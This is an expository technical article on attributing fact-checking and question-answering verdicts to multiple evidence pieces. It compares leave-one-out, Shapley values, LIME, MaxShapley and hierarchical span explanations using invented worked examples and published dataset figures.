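# Explaining decisions that rest on several separate pieces of evidence in fact checking and question answering

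## What does it mean for a decision to rest on several pieces of evidence?

Automated fact checking uses computer models to judge whether written evidence supports a claim. In question answering, a related task, a model reads passages of text and answers a question. In both tasks, the evidence needed for a decision can be spread across several places, such as a sentence in one encyclopedia article and a table cell in another, with neither enough on its own. A full explanation of such a decision identifies the pieces of evidence that affected it and shows whether they did so in combination.

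### The two tasks and their datasets

A fact-checking system usually works in two stages. First, a retriever searches a collection of documents for text that may be relevant to the claim. Each sentence, table cell or passage it returns is a piece of evidence. A second model, the verifier, then reads the claim together with these pieces and outputs a verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information. The verifier seldom receives all the necessary evidence and nothing else. In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) ran an existing retriever on claims written from Wikipedia and took five sentences and three tables from each of the five documents it found. These selections included only 36% of the pieces that human annotators had marked as necessary, and 93% of the selected pieces were not marked as necessary.

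In question answering, the input is a question and some passages, and the output is usually yes, no or a short span copied from the passages. Answering a multi-hop question requires linking facts from at least two separate places. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader first has to find out that this is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. Yorke, whom the question never names, is the "bridge entity" that connects the two facts.

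Researchers study both tasks on public datasets in which annotators marked the evidence needed for each label or answer, known as the gold evidence. For FEVER, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences, alter many of them, and judge the results against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. Of the 185,445 claims, only 16.82% need several sentences in combination, and 12.15% need sentences from more than one page. One such claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it requires one page for the riots' location, Los Angeles County, and another for that county's population rank.

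Claims in later datasets need more evidence. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) added tables and longer claims. Each of its 87,026 claims needs, on average, 1.4 sentences and 3.3 table cells. Each of the 26,171 claims in *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) draws on two to four Wikipedia articles. Annotators lengthened claims by replacing a name with a description taken from another article. For example, they replaced the name of the racing driver Patrick Carpentier with a description of him as Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season, so a checker had to find one more article. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. The evidence for each claim is a set of questions, about 2.6 on average, with answers from the web.

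The question-answering dataset HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, each written from a pair of paragraphs. In its standard test, the model receives that pair and eight distractors, which are other paragraphs found by searching with the question. When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of the questions by hand, 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity first, 27% compared two things, and 6% needed only one paragraph.

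MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built them from simple questions in older datasets, joining two when the answer to the first was a name that occurred in the second. Answering "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", for example, requires knowing that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. They discarded pairs if trained models could still answer the second question with the first question's answer removed from it. They also made an unanswerable version of each question by removing every statement of one intermediate answer from its paragraphs. The dataset remains in use, for example in *ConRAG* (2026).

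### One claim, two articles

In an invented example of these combinations, the claim is "The director of *The Glass Harbour* was born in Porto." A retriever has found two sentences in two articles.

- A, from the article on the film: "*The Glass Harbour* is a 1987 drama by the director Ines Valdo."
- B, from the article on the director: "Ines Valdo was born in Porto."

Sentence A has no information about Porto and sentence B has none about the film, so a reader needs both to call the claim supported. This makes A and B conjunctive evidence, which means pieces that support the output only when all of them are present.

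Sentence B is also hard to find, because nothing in the claim mentions Valdo. In *Claim-Dissector*, Fajcik, Motlicek and Smrz (2022) describe this as evidence that nobody could mark as relevant without other evidence. The difficulty also appears in HoVer, where Jiang and colleagues searched by word overlap with the claim and kept the top 100 documents. This recovered every needed article for 80% of the two-article claims, 39% of the three-article claims and 15% of the four-article claims.

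Researchers measure how much a set S of evidence pieces contributes with a value function, v(S), which is the model's score for its original output when only the pieces in S are left in the input. Computing v(S) doesn't require access to the model's internals. In fact checking, researchers delete every piece outside S, run the verifier again on the remaining evidence and the unchanged claim, and record the probability of its original verdict. Bussotti and colleagues query two of their verifiers on 500 such subsets for every claim they explain.

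Even with no evidence, v can be well above zero, because a verifier can use the wording of the claim or what it learned in training. The HoVer baseline labelled 63.7% of claims correctly without evidence and 81.2% with all the gold evidence, in a two-way task where guessing gets about half right.

The table gives invented values of v for a verifier that behaves as a careful reader would. The verifier's original verdict is "supported" in every row.

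| Pair of pieces | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive: A and B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Redundant: C and D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Conflicting: B and E, with A always present | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the retriever has found a festival programme (C) and a newspaper review (D), each of which states in a single sentence that the Porto-born Ines Valdo directed the film. This evidence is redundant because either piece is enough for the output. Redundant evidence is common. Annotators accepted more than one sentence as evidence for 31.75% of FEVER claims, nearly twice the share of claims that require combining sentences, so in many of the remaining cases the sentences are presumably alternatives. FEVEROUS records alternatives explicitly. A claim can have up to three evidence sets, each sufficient for the verdict by itself,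 and the sets may overlap. The film claim could also have overlapping sets. If a list of people from Porto includes Valdo, the list can replace B, but sentence A is still needed.

In the third row the retriever has found A and B again, and also sentence E, from an old interview: "Ines Valdo was born in Braga." B and E are conflicting evidence because B pushes the output towards "supported" and E pushes it towards "refuted". They conflict only when A is present, since without A neither birthplace is relevant to the film. AVeriTeC has a fourth verdict for such cases, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Between 6% and 8% of its claims have this label. Research on explanation has made little use of these claims so far. Bussotti and colleagues had to leave them out because none of the verifiers they examined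 ever predicts that verdict.

In a comparison question, by contrast, neither piece of evidence leads to the other, and the two are combined only in the final step. "Were Ines Valdo and Tomas Reen born in the same city?" needs B and a sentence about Reen's birthplace. Whether a question needs both pieces depends on its wording. Yang and colleagues point out that asking whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK takes only the article on Iron Maiden, whereas asking whether the two bands come from the same country takes both articles. Evidence for comparison questions is also easier to find, because the questions usually name both subjects. When the HotpotQA baseline had to search all of Wikipedia instead of ten given paragraphs, its F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions.

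Whether pieces of evidence are conjunctive depends on the claim and the verdict as much as on the pieces. Take the claim "Ines Valdo, who was born in Porto, directed *The Glass Harbour*." Supporting it still takes both A and B, but refuting it takes only E, because E contradicts something the claim states about Valdo by name. E alone does not refute the original wording, because a reader without A does not know that Valdo is the director. Similarly, the FEVEROUS guidelines required annotators to verify every part of a supported claim, but evidence against one part was enough for a refuted claim.

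Evidence that plainly contradicts a detail of a claim may still not refute the claim. Jiang and colleagues discuss a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The evidence is a sentence about an English director's film from that year. "English" contradicts "American", but Bale could have appeared in another 2010 film, so the correct label is "not enough information". Their annotators struggled with such cases. On a sample of 100, a second annotator's label matched the majority only 63% of the time. The team merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into one class, which raised the match to 90%.

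### Testing an explanation against the model

Attribution means assigning parts of a model's output to parts of its input. The most common form gives each piece of evidence its own number, called a single-piece score, and ranks the pieces by these scores. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model did. This is separate from whether it convinces readers, who may believe an explanation that is wrong about the model or find a faithful one absurd, for instance when the model relied on a stray word.

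Two common tests of faithfulness change the input and run the model again. The deletion test removes the parts that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. The fall should be large if those parts drove the output. The sufficiency test keeps only those parts and measures how much of the score remains. For the film claim, deleting A lowers v from 0.9 to 0.1. Keeping only A also gives 0.1, while keeping A and B gives the full 0.9.

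A common summary of the deletion test is AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve". In its simplest version it is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after the top-ranked words are removed:

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) − p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ without its k top-ranked words) ]

Here N is the number of test examples, xᵢ is the i-th input, and ŷᵢ is the class the model predicted for the full input. If the explanation ranks whole pieces of evidence instead of words, the bracket equals v(all pieces) minus v(all pieces except the top k).

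AOPC can also refer to a fuller measure. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) repeat the deletion for every k from 0 up to some limit K, plot the falls, and take the area the curve defines. They do the same for the sufficiency test, which compares the full input with the top k parts alone, so a small value is good. AOPC figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same version and the same k. Both tests start from a ranking, and how well a ranking suits evidence that works jointly is a separate question.

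### Justified, marked, used

The evidence that justifies a verdict, the evidence that people marked, and the evidence that the model used are different things, but they are easy to confuse because they can be the same pieces. In the film example, all three could be A and B.

Justification is a relation between the claim and the text, independent of any model, but whether a text justifies a verdict still depends partly on convention. Suppose the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence is a sentence calling her a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues told FEVER's annotators to choose "not enough information", since a person can hold two citizenships. Aly and colleagues found that verdict unnatural, and their guidelines for FEVEROUS treat the claim as refuted.

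Gold evidence is what some annotators selected in limited time. Thorne and colleagues compared their gold evidence with the selections of expert annotators, who searched the whole of Wikipedia without a suggested time limit. The experts also chose 95.42% of the sentences the ordinary annotators had chosen, but the ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the sentences the experts chose. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them entries from his list of films. A sentence outside the gold evidence may therefore be good evidence, in which case a model that relied on it made no mistake. Annotators also differ in which sentences they select. HotpotQA's workers agreed less about the supporting sentences than about the answers.

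What the model used is a fact about the model, and only experiments on the model can establish it. Imagine a verifier that gives the film claim 0.9 whenever B is present, with or without A, because "Porto" and "born" occur in both claim and sentence. Its verdict is correct. A and B together justify that verdict, and annotators would mark both. But this verifier never used A, and an explanation that showed the two sentences side by side would be convincing and unfaithful. (How often real models behave like this is a matter for experiments.)

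Bussotti and colleagues prompted several large language models to give a verdict and list the evidence that supported it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists separated useful pieces from noise more accurately than any other method on four of five datasets. But these scores measure agreement with the gold evidence, and the researchers caution that they do not establish whether the listed pieces drove the verdict.

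## What do scores for single sentences or passages miss?

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME are common attribution methods that remove pieces of evidence and summarize the changes in the verifier's score, v, as one number per piece. These numbers show which pieces mattered, but they can be identical whether the verifier had to combine two sentences or the two sentences merely repeat each other.

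### Removing one piece at a time

Leave-one-out removes a single piece i from the full set of evidence D and records how far the score falls:

LOO(i) = v(D) − v(D without i)

This takes n + 1 runs of the verifier for n pieces. In the film example, sentence A names the director and sentence B gives her birthplace. Removing either one lowers v from 0.9 to 0.1, so A and B each score 0.8. The festival programme (C) and the newspaper review (D) each contain the whole answer. Removing only one of them leaves v at 0.9, so both score 0.

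A relevant piece of evidence can score 0. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, describe a set of three documents in which two have the same good content and the third contributes nothing. Leave-one-out gives all three a value of about zero, and discarding both good documents because of their scores would remove all the useful content from the set.

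The scores of 0.8 are also hard to interpret. They add up to 1.6, although the evidence raised v by only 0.8, because leave-one-out credits the entire rise to A and again to B. In *MAXSHAPLEY*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) count this as a defect because they want to divide payments among the websites behind an answer.

### Averaging over every order

Shapley values avoid both problems. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Applied to evidence, the idea is to add the pieces one at a time in a random order and note how much v rises as each one arrives. The Shapley value of piece i is its average rise over all possible orders:

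φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i. Two pieces have only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ(A) = ½ [ v(A) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(A and B) − v(B) ]

In the conjunctive case, A and B each add nothing when placed first and 0.8 when placed second, which averages to 0.4. In the redundant case, C and D each add 0.8 when placed first and nothing when placed second, which also averages to 0.4. All four sentences have the same score, even though the verdict needs both A and B but only one of C and D.

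These are exact values, so more computation would not separate the two cases. Patel and colleagues list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- The scores add up to the total gain in v.
- Interchangeable pieces get equal scores.
- A piece that never changes v gets zero.
- If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The first two conditions already settle the film example, because there is a gain of 0.8 to divide between two interchangeable pieces. Each would also get 0.4 if either sentence alone raised v halfway, to 0.5. The cases differ in whether a piece contributes when it arrives first or when it arrives second, and the average removes that difference. (In terms of interactions, A and B have a positive one and C and D a negative one.)

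Reading leave-one-out scores and Shapley values together would help with two pieces of evidence, since leave-one-out gives 0.8 in one case and 0 in the other, but it fails with four. Suppose the claim is "The director of *The Glass Harbour* was born in Porto and its composer was born in Lyon." Sentences A and B cover the director, while F names the composer and G gives his birthplace. If each complete pair adds 0.4 to v, all four sentences have a leave-one-out score of 0.4 and a Shapley value of 0.2. These scores would be the same if A were paired with G and B with F.

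### Fitting a linear formula

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes random groups of pieces and records v each time. It then fits a linear formula that approximates v as a constant, called the intercept, plus a fixed amount for each piece that is present. Those fixed amounts are the scores.

For the film example, the formula that best fits all four subsets, weighted equally, again gives every sentence 0.4, and only the intercepts differ.

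| Method | Conjunctive: A, B | Redundant: C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.4, 0.4 (intercept −0.1) | 0.4, 0.4 (intercept 0.3) |

The fitted formula is off by 0.2 on every subset. For the conjunctive pair, it is too high when one sentence is present and too low when both or neither are. For the redundant pair, the errors are reversed. These errors are the evidence that A and B worked jointly, but the explanation leaves them out. LIME usually gives more weight to subsets that resemble the full input, and the stronger this weighting is, the closer its scores are to leave-one-out scores.

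Researchers often estimate Shapley values with a linear fit too, because exact values require v for all 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a trillion for 40 pieces of evidence. Kernel SHAP, part of the widely used SHAP family of methods, samples subsets and fits a linear formula to them, with weights that make the fitted amounts approximate the Shapley values. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that its sampling favours very small and very large subsets.

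Another way to save computation is to group the pieces. Ye and Yoganarasimhan cluster documents with similar content, compute Shapley values for the clusters, and divide each cluster's value equally among its members. This works well for near-copies such as C and D. But it can't show that A depends on B, because it still gives only one number per document.

### Scores for real verifiers

Bussotti and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on fact-checking models, with each sentence or table cell as one unit. All their explanations have the same additive form:

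prediction ≈ Σ contribution(eᵢ) + intercept

The researchers used four datasets: FEVEROUS, SciFact, FM2 and AVeriTeC. FEVEROUS appears in two versions, one with all three verdicts and one without "not enough information". SciFact has claims by experts with evidence from scientific papers, and FM2 has claims that players of an online game wrote to be hard to check. In each dataset, the researchers mixed the gold evidence with irrelevant pieces, which they call noise.

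The researchers used five verifiers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and GFCE, a model that learns to give a verdict and pick out the useful evidence at the same time. They only prompted the other three, the large language models Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LIME and SHAP were too expensive to run on GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude, which were available only through a paid interface. With Llama, the researchers ran only 100 altered inputs per explanation instead of 500, so they describe its results as qualitative.

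The main test was to separate useful pieces of evidence from noise. Each piece's score was the sum of the absolute sizes of its contributions, which was compared with a threshold chosen on 100 training claims. SHAP was more accurate than LIME in 62% of comparisons. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed pieces and false alarms, was higher in 69% of comparisons for useful evidence and 54% for noise.

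GFCE has an explainer built into its verifier, so these scores can be compared with that explainer's output. Across three measures and five dataset versions, LIME and SHAP beat the built-in explainer in 13 of 15 comparisons. Bussotti and colleagues conclude that the verifier had learned more about which evidence was useful than its own explainer showed. The result is good evidence that removing pieces reveals something real about GFCE, but the comparison still used the gold evidence as its standard, and the choice of threshold affects the figures.

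Noise was much easier to recognise than useful evidence, perhaps partly because some evidence is conjunctive. In the FEVEROUS versions, the retriever missed most of the gold pieces, so a sentence like B will often have reached the verifier without its partner A. Removing B then changes nothing, so its correct score is zero, but the test would count that as an error because annotators marked B as useful. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but comparing claims with complete and incomplete evidence would show it.

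The researchers used the intercept to judge how much a verdict depended on something other than the evidence. When RoBERTa chose between two verdicts on FEVEROUS, useful evidence accounted for most of the score for "refuted". For "supported", only the intercept was clearly different from zero, which suggests that the model predicts "supported" when it finds nothing to refute the claim. On AVeriTeC, the intercept dominated for every verdict with both RoBERTa and GFCE.

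Bussotti and colleagues warn against treating the intercept as the effect of the claim, since it also absorbs the model's default behaviour. Another reason for caution with LIME is that its intercept can differ from the verifier's score without evidence. In the film example, that score is 0.1 in both cases, but the fitted intercepts are −0.1 and 0.3. Exact Shapley values avoid this problem because they add up to the gain over the score without evidence.

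They also ranked the pieces of evidence for each claim by contribution and averaged the contributions at each rank. The verifiers relied mainly on a few pieces, although Llama appeared to rely on more of them. With GFCE, even the strongest evidence for a "supported" or "refuted" verdict contributed at most 0.2.

The pieces of evidence that a verdict strictly needs have equal Shapley values. If a claim requires five pieces and one scores far above the others, the verifier probably didn't use all five. Roughly equal scores are ambiguous, because they occur both when the verifier needs every piece and when the pieces are redundant.

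The study paid little attention to conflicting evidence, even apart from the AVeriTeC claims it excluded. The useful-or-noise test ignored the direction of each contribution, and the ranking left out pieces that counted against the verdict. This was a missed opportunity, because signed scores can show a conflict. For B and E, the sentences that give Valdo different birthplaces, the Shapley values for "supported" are 0.65 and −0.25 when A is always present. A reader can see the conflict from the opposite signs, but not that it depends on A.

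### Answers written from retrieved documents

A verifier picks one of a few labels, but many question-answering systems write their answers in free text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives documents that a retriever has found and writes an answer based on them. To compute v, researchers keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable the model finds it with only some of the documents:

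v(S) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens of the original answer, question, S)

Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model produces one by one. A higher v means the documents in S make the original answer more likely.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early method of this type, divides the context into sentences and fits a sparse linear model of v that gives most sentences a weight of zero. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *TokenShapley* that a score for a whole sentence is too coarse when the sentence contains several facts, so they score individual tokens. But scoring smaller units does not address the problem of joint evidence. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, describe ContextCite as an extension of LIME, and its formula likewise has no term for the combined effect of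 two sentences.

Nematov and colleagues used whole documents as units and compared exact Shapley values with approximations that use fewer subsets. They took 200 questions from two datasets, each with ten documents, five of them relevant. With ten documents, an exact calculation needed 1,024 subsets, while the approximations used 32, 64 or 100. *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on the same work, reports that Kernel SHAP and ContextCite ranked the documents much as exact Shapley values did. The methods were less successful at finding the group of documents whose removal would lower v most, which the researchers attribute to relationships between documents.

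To study those relationships, they wrote small sets of documents about invented places and people:

- **Redundancy.** The question asks about the weather in Suvsambil. One document says that it is sunny there, and another says that the sun is shining there today.
- **Complementarity.** The question asks for the professions of two people, and each document gives one.
- **Synergy.** The question asks about the weather in the capital of Suvsambil. One document names Savrak as the capital, and another says that Savrak is sunny.

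The synergy test corresponds to sentences A and B. Nematov and colleagues report that the methods scored documents too low when they had to be combined. They conclude that scores alone may not be enough and suggest also measuring interactions.

However, the scores may not have been too low. If the tested model (Mistral, Llama or Qwen) answered "sunny" from the Savrak document alone, a low score for the document that names the capital would be faithful.

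They also write, incorrectly, that Shapley's conditions generally fail for retrieved documents because the effects of documents on v do not add up. The conditions constrain how a method assigns scores, and Shapley values satisfy them for any v. The documents' effects mean only that v cannot be written as a sum of one score per document, so exact Shapley values can meet the conditions and still be the same for A and B as for C and D.

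The logarithm in v also affects which documents appear to have a joint effect. In the complementarity test, suppose each half of the answer has probability 0.1 without its document and 0.9 with it. If the halves are independent, the whole answer has probability 0.01 with no documents, 0.09 with one and 0.81 with both. The first document adds 0.08 and the second adds 0.72, so the pair looks almost conjunctive. On the logarithmic scale, each document adds about 2.2 whichever comes first, so the pair has no joint effect.

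Randl and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for each pair of document and answer token. These values can separate complementary documents, because one affects the words for the first profession and the other affects those for the second. But they do not separate A from B, which both affect the same word.

One study tested whether the generator, the model that writes the answer, relies on the documents that the retriever ranked highest. Relevant documents consistently scored high, and irrelevant ones scored close to zero. But with some combinations of retriever and generator, the generator either ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one for more than 70% of questions.

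To summarize this match, Randl and colleagues count a document as used if its share of the positive scores exceeds 1.5 divided by the number of documents. With three documents the cutoff is one half, so at most one can exceed it. Their measure therefore cannot show that an answer depended equally on two of the three.

### Can a sum of maxima represent joint evidence?

MaxShapley, the method of Patel and colleagues, computes Shapley values without rerunning the model on subsets of sources. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points, then rates from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources I is

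U(I) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max over i in I of vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is the rating of source i on key point j, and wⱼ is the weight of that point. Only the highest-rated source for each key point counts, which makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. For a single key point, the method sorts the ratings from lowest to highest and divides each step up equally among the sources that reach it. For example, if two sources are rated 0.3 and 0.9, they share the first 0.3 equally and the second source gets the remaining 0.6, so their scores are 0.15 and 0.75.

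Patel and colleagues tested it on questions with six candidate sources each, after relabelling the relevant sources by hand. On MuSiQue with GPT-4.1 nano, the overlap between its top sources and the labelled ones was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. This took 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values the usual way, by rerunning the model. The overlap was lower on questions with more than two hops, though the average over MuSiQue's full development set was above 0.70.

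The formula represents redundant evidence well. If C and D both have a rating of 0.8 on one key point, then C alone, D alone and the two together are all worth 0.8. It cannot represent two sources that are both necessary for one key point. The larger of two ratings is never more than their sum, so for any ratings and any number of key points,

U(A and B) ≤ U(A) + U(B)

Conjunctive evidence requires the opposite. Measured from the score without evidence, A and B are worth 0 separately and 0.8 together.

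MaxShapley avoids the difficulty when the language model splits the answer finely enough. One question is about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The resulting key points are that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. For the claim about *The Glass Harbour*, the key points would be that Valdo directed the film and that she was born in Porto. Each sentence would then fully support one point and get half the credit.

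A conjunctive pair gets the same split of credit, but the formula counts each sentence as half an answer, while neither sentence alone helped the verifier in the example. Measuring agreement with labels of relevant sources can't reveal this difference.

The result also depends on how the key points are split. Suppose the only key point is "The director of *The Glass Harbour* was born in Porto." On Patel and colleagues' rating scale, 0.3 means that a source has some relevant information but lacks key details. If A and B are each rated 0.3, the pair also scores 0.3, although together they fully establish the point. Comparison questions carry a similar risk. If the conclusion that two people were born in the same city remains a key point, it has no good source, because no single source establishes it.

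The paper's appendix gives a broader version of the method that comes closer. It uses a function g to make the value of a key point depend on how many sources cover it. Patel and colleagues propose functions that give some extra value to a second source as confirmation. Their theorem also allows a function they don't discuss, with g = 0 for a single source and g = 1 for two or more. This would make A and B worthless separately and valuable together. But g only counts sources, so two copies of A would have the same value as A and B.

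MaxShapley also differs from the other methods because it rates how well the sources support the answer, not whether the model that wrote the answer used them. That may be acceptable for deciding whom to pay, but it means the scores can't be taken as a faithful explanation of the model.

### What single-piece scores do well

When scores are used to divide money, it is acceptable for A and B to have the same scores as C and D. Two sources that contribute equally should arguably receive equal payments, whether they complement or duplicate each other. Shapley values are also much fairer by this standard than simple rules. Ye and Yoganarasimhan compared such rules with exact Shapley values on summaries of Amazon reviews. Giving every review the same credit produced an average error of more than 150%, and giving credit by relevance to the query produced an average error of more than 30%.

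Scores for single pieces of evidence are easy to read. Ten pieces need only ten scores, while scoring every pair would take 45 and scoring every subset 1,024. Single-piece scores are also quick to compute when the verifier is small. In tests by Bussotti and colleagues, LIME and SHAP took a few seconds per claim with RoBERTa and tens of seconds with larger verifiers. On FEVEROUS with RoBERTa, LIME and SHAP also identified evidence better than two methods that require access to the model's internals.

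Scores for single pieces are most reliable for finding text that made no difference. A piece that never changes v, whichever other pieces are present, has a Shapley value of exactly zero. Experiments agree with this. Bussotti and colleagues found noise easier to identify than useful evidence, and Randl and colleagues found that scores for irrelevant documents clustered near zero. Many decisions, including those on most FEVER claims, also don't require combining evidence, so there is no combination for the scores to miss.

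These strengths make the scores useful for screening. A researcher could discard the pieces that had no effect and then examine the rest together, much as Nematov and colleagues advise studying interactions among the documents with high scores. Leave-one-out is a poor choice for screening because it would discard both C and D.

Shapley values are safer, but the cutoff has to be low. Suppose the verdict on the film claim needs A together with either B or a list of people from Porto that includes Valdo. A then has a Shapley value of 0.53, and B and the list have 0.13 each. A cutoff of 0.2 would leave only A, and with A alone the verifier's score is 0.1, the same as with no evidence.

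## Why can explanations built from neighbouring spans not link distant evidence?

A hierarchical explanation is a tree that combines words or spans into larger groups and scores each group. These scores can show that two parts of a text have an effect together that neither has alone. Early methods merge only neighbours, so two distant sentences can appear together only in a group that also contains everything between them. Some newer methods drop this restriction, called the adjacency rule, but even an unrestricted tree cannot show that one sentence has a separate joint effect with each of two others.

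### Building a tree by merging or splitting

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, introduced ACD, short for agglomerative contextual decomposition, which builds the tree from the bottom up. It starts with a score for every word. It then takes the highest-scoring groups, extends each by one adjacent word, and ranks the extended groups by how much the extra word changed the score:

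interaction = score(group with the new word) − score(group)

These steps repeat until the tree covers the whole sentence. The researchers illustrate this with a model that classifies "not very good" as negative. "Very" and "good" first combine into a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" makes it negative. Separate scores for the three words would not show this reversal.

ACD needs access to the model's internals, because it follows each group of words through the layers of the network to separate its contribution from that of the other words. HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) introduced in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, needs only the model's outputs. It works from the top down, starting with the whole text and repeatedly cutting a span in two where the halves interact least. For the first cut, the interaction is

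φ(left, right) = f(both) − f(left) − f(right) + f(neither)

Here f is the model's probability for its original prediction when a padding token replaces all the other words. If φ is zero, the effects of the two halves add up.

In one of the researchers' examples, a model classifies the film review "a waste of good performance" as negative. The table gives invented probabilities for the four possible first cuts, with f(both) = 0.90 and f(neither) = 0.50.

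| Cut | f(left) | f(right) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / waste of good performance | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| a waste / of good performance | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| a waste of / good performance | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| a waste of good / performance | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

HEDGE makes the cut with the lowest φ, which separates "a" from "waste of good performance". To split the remaining phrase, it calculates φ for each possible cut with and without "a" and averages the two values. If "a" makes no difference, the lowest average is 0.03, so the second cut separates "performance" from "waste of good". The third cut divides "waste of good" into "waste" and "of good", and the fourth separates "of" from "good".

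HEDGE also scores each span by itself, as the probability of the predicted class minus that of the next most likely class. In this example, "waste of good" scores 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84, slightly more than the whole sentence's 0.80. It is also the most important span in Chen and colleagues' published tree, where "waste" turns the positive phrase "of good" negative.

They also tried merging upwards with the same interaction formula, but this joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree. They attribute this to the many small features in the bottom layer, which make the interaction scores less accurate, and to the errors accumulating as groups merge.

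As written, HEDGE splits the text where φ is lowest, which is not always where it is closest to zero. Redundant pieces have a negative φ because the second adds nothing once the first is present. For example, the festival programme (C) and the newspaper review (D) each contain everything needed for the film claim, and their φ is −0.8. HEDGE would therefore separate two sentences that repeat each other before separating two unrelated ones.

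### Reasons for the adjacency rule

The rule makes explanations easier to read. A continuous span is usually a phrase, and a tree of continuous spans fits neatly above the sentence it explains. Singh and colleagues wanted to display only a few of the many possible groups, citing research in psychology and philosophy suggesting that people prefer simple but informative explanations.

Some evidence suggests that short phrases help readers. Chen and colleagues showed nine crowd workers the highest-scoring word or phrase, of at most five words, from each of 100 film reviews and asked them to guess the model's prediction. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE and 85% with LIME, which scores single words. They matched only 68% of the time with ACD, which also produces continuous phrases, so continuity alone does not make an explanation informative.

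The rule also makes the search smaller. A text of n units has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but only n − 1 of them are neighbours. HEDGE also relies on neighbours when it measures the interaction between two spans. In principle, it should average φ over every combination of the other spans, which means 256 combinations for each pair when there are ten spans. HEDGE assumes that words and phrases interact mainly with their neighbours, so it varies only the two nearest spans, which leaves four combinations.

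These are good reasons when the units are words in one sentence. "Not" usually stands near the word it negates, and a group such as "not … of … the" would mean little to a reader. The reasons are weaker when the units are pieces of evidence. A reader can understand two complete sentences side by side, wherever they came from, and ten pieces form only 45 pairs to check.

### Ten sentences in a row

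Suppose a verifier receives ten sentences of evidence for the film claim. The second sentence, A, names Ines Valdo as the director, and the ninth, B, gives her birthplace as Porto. The adjacency rule excludes most of the groups that could explain the verdict, including the pair A and B.

| | Ten pieces | Forty pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 780 |
| Neighbouring pairs | 9 | 39 |
| Possible groups | 1,023 | about 1.1 trillion |
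| Continuous groups | 55 | 820 |

The right-hand column matches the number of pieces that Bussotti and colleagues retrieved for each claim. Under the rule, a tree could directly join only 5% of the possible pairs of those pieces. Some neighbours would also come from different documents and would be adjacent only because of the order of the list.

The smallest span containing both A and B runs from sentence 2 to sentence 9, so it includes six other sentences. Even if those six are irrelevant, the tree cannot fully identify the pair. The span from 2 to 9 has a value of 0.9, while every smaller span inside it lacks A or B and has a value of 0.1. Comparing the larger span with the span from 3 to 9 would show that A matters, and comparing it with the span from 2 to 8 would show that B matters. But these two smaller spans overlap without either containing the other, so one tree cannot include both.

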